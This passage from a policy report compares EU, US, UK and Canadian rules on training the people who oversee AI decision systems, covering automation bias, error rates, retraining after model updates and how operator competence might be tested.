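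- **Article 14** requires the supplier to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it.
- **Article 26** requires the organisation using the system to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 13 would give a trainer much of the information needed for a lesson on error rates. For the screening clinic, this would include sensitivity and specificity but probably not the clinic's own base rate, which the supplier may not know. Article 14 is one-sided because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. It also applies to suppliers, who might try to comply by adding an on-screen reminder, like the "Verify" prompt that failed in Skitka's flight simulation.

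These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into products. The Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that introduces an eligibility score in mid-2027 could therefore use it for three years before having to appoint competent overseers.

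The Commission can also limit Articles 13 and 14 for products covered by safety laws that offer at least equal protection. That power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to choose competent overseers.

### Tools that only "support" a decision

In the US, OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires training for operators of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI qualifies when it plays this role in diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. Small pilot projects are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement in some circumstances. The memorandum was still current in December 2025, when OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*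 (2025) referred agencies to it.

Agencies have some room to decide that a tool isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact. If so, the training requirement doesn't apply to the staff who use it.

The rule does not cover the tool because a person makes the decision, but an untrained person may simply follow the tool. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, found signs of this in recruitment when it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes its main finding, that many employers were probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement.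 Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many of them had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on an employer's own description of its tools when deciding who needs training.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that Canada's directive also covers partly automated decisions. Departments assess each system's likely impact, and the training requirements increase with the impact level. A draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, sets out the requirements for the lower levels, and the directive itself adds those for level IV.

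| Impact of the decisions | Training for staff |
|---|---|
| I, little or none | None |
| II, moderate | Documents on the system's design and functions |
| III, high | Documents and training courses |
| IV, very high | Documents, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |

This is closer to the FAA's scale than anything in the other texts, but level II looks too lenient, because a decision with a moderate effect on somebody's benefits would not meet the FAA's condition for learning by reading alone.

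### What staff should learn

The binding texts specify very little about what the training must cover. OMB says it must fit the particular system and its use, and enable operators to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires training in the system's design, function and implementation, so that staff can review, explain and oversee it. A department could meet either requirement without teaching operators about false alarms.

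The UK guidance gives trainers far more material. The April 2024 version of the ICO's *Task 5*, part of its advice on explaining AI decisions, names two biases. "Decision-automation bias" means trusting too much in a system's objectivity or certainty. "Automation-distrust bias", which is close to algorithm aversion, means disregarding a system's output because of general scepticism about AI.

The ICO also wants staff to understand confidence intervals and error bars, and to know that performance measures can conflict. The threshold table for the screening clinic would illustrate such a conflict.

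The guidance's examples of statistical mistakes are less balanced than its list of biases. They are overconfidence in a prediction because past data were consistent, seeing significance in any cluster of data points, and overlooking social patterns that the statistics miss. All three involve trusting the data too much, and they omit base-rate neglect. Under the guidance, staff should also apply results to each person's circumstances, which is sound advice when they have relevant information that the model lacks. But it gives them little help in judging when that information justifies overruling a score.

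The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then changed the UK's rules on automated decisions. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a revised draft of its separate guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, people who review automated decisions need training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, so the UK's expectations may become firmer.

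The most practical list of training topics is in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper recommends teaching operators how the system works, what they are supposed to achieve, and how to take back control. It also recommends showing them sample cases in which the system was wrong and teaching them how to respond to the most common failures.

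Operators may also need to know which kind of error to watch for. If a bank's software blocks a legitimate payment, a customer is annoyed, but a missed breast cancer can be fatal. Where a task has no clear right answer, the paper recommends giving operators criteria for a good decision. Such criteria would have helped Allegheny's call screeners weigh the risk score against their own judgement.

The paper cites the 2008 Berlin experiment to support showing operators examples of failures, and concludes that exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. It leaves out the finding that practice on missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. An organisation that followed the recommendation but chose its sample failures carelessly could therefore fail to reduce one form of the bias.

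### What triggers a repeat

US policy on repeating operator training has become weaker. In 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* directed agencies to update or repeat training when a significant modification made the training inaccurate. It also named automation bias as a problem that training should combat. The 2025 memorandum that replaced it includes neither point in its minimum practices. Agencies must still train operators periodically, at intervals they choose.

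The new memorandum's definition of a "significant modification" includes an update that alters the AI's impact and makes earlier training "misleading to users". The update that moved Marvin's weak spot in the assembly-line game might well qualify. But OMB uses the term when it tells agencies to plan for reassessing a system's impact, and doesn't say that they must retrain operators. An agency could still reasonably conclude that misleading training is not "sufficient".

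In Canada, departments must review a system's impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. A retrained model may make different mistakes while doing the same job for the same people, so retraining wouldn't clearly trigger a review. A review would change the training requirement only if it moved the system to another impact level.

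The AI Act sets no interval for training either. Article 13 requires suppliers to describe changes they planned in advance, much like the FDA's change plans, but the Act doesn't require anyone to teach these changes to staff. Article 26 may do so indirectly, because it requires the people who oversee a system to have the necessary competence, and a doctor who knows only the old version's errors arguably lacks the competence to oversee the new one. Regulators have yet to apply the article to such a case.

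| Text | Interpreting output | Error rates | Bias in users | Periodic training | Retraining after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Not named | Not named | Not named | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Yes | Supplier must report accuracy | Over-reliance only | No | No |
| ICO, *Task 5* | Yes | Yes | Over-reliance and distrust | Continuing education, no interval | No |
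| Canada's directive | Not named | Not named | Not named | Level IV only | No |
| OMB, 2024 (replaced) | Yes | Not named | Automation bias | Yes | Yes |
| OMB, 2025 | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not expressly |
| TechDispatch | Limits and sample failures | False positives and negatives | Automation bias | No | No |

The last column is the emptiest, and its only clear "yes" is for a text that is no longer in force. An organisation could take training content from the ICO and TechDispatch and a training schedule from OMB, but it would have to write its own rule for model updates.

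### Attendance or competence

There is a good case for making training compulsory, because it takes staff time and employers may have other reasons to say little about a system, as Allegheny County did when it feared manipulation. A duty like Canada's to teach a system's design and function would have made the county's secrecy harder to defend. Duties on suppliers matter too, because a hospital can't easily teach error rates that the supplier does not disclose.

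The main objection to these duties is that an employer can meet them with an attendance list, without showing that staff are competent. Even for decisions with the gravest effects, Canada requires proof only that staff completed the training, and the amended Article 4 expressly does not require any particular level of knowledge. Physicians who took the 20-hour course in Lahore, which was longer than any of these texts requires, were still vulnerable to planted errors.

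OMB's wording leaves more room for a real test because it requires agencies to provide "training, assessment, and oversight for operators". But it doesn't set a pass mark or explain what the assessment should measure. A quiz on definitions would be a poor choice, because the debiasing experiments by Morewedge and colleagues showed that naming a bias and avoiding it are different skills.

A better test would give operators past cases, some where the system was right and some where it was wrong, and count how often they accepted and rejected its output. It would need a fair number of cases. The pass mark might be, for example, rejecting 70% of the wrong outputs.

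| Wrong outputs in the test | Weak operator, who rejects 50% on average, passes | Good operator, who rejects 80% on average, fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% of the time | 12% of the time |
| 40 | 1% of the time | 4% of the time |

A test with ten wrong outputs leaves too many results to chance. Forty would be enough to tell these two operators apart, but the test would also need about as many right outputs, or an operator could pass by rejecting everything. At two minutes a case, 80 cases take 2 hours and 40 minutes. That is reasonable for a radiologist or a benefits officer, whose mistakes can do serious harm, but excessive for somebody who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

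The new wording of Article 4 is therefore easier to defend than it first appears. A law that covers every workplace can hardly require a test like this everywhere. If it demanded a guaranteed level of literacy, many employers would probably buy an easy quiz. The competence requirement belongs in Article 26, which applies to high-risk systems, so the delay to that article seems a greater loss than the change to Article 4.

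### Evidence on compliance and effect

Most evidence on compliance concerns human review in general, not training. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the new draft guidance, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance. The official could confirm that a training course took place, but would need test results to know whether it had worked.

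US agencies had until April 2026 to document their minimum practices for high-impact AI, including operator training, and must stop using systems that don't comply. They must also publish summaries of any waivers. These records could show which operators an agency has excused from training, but not what the others learned.

There seems to be no study that measures whether any of these duties has changed how operators use AI. The nearest evidence is about oversight itself, from field experiments that TechDispatch describes. The Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some of them received recommendations from an AI that was designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

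The experiments did not test training, but they suggest a limit to what it can do. An operator may recognise a bad recommendation and still accept it because their employer would prefer that. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an extreme example. Its software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for checking. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly. According to TechDispatch, the staff understood enough to overrule the system, so a course on its error rates would have done little good while the targets stayed in place.
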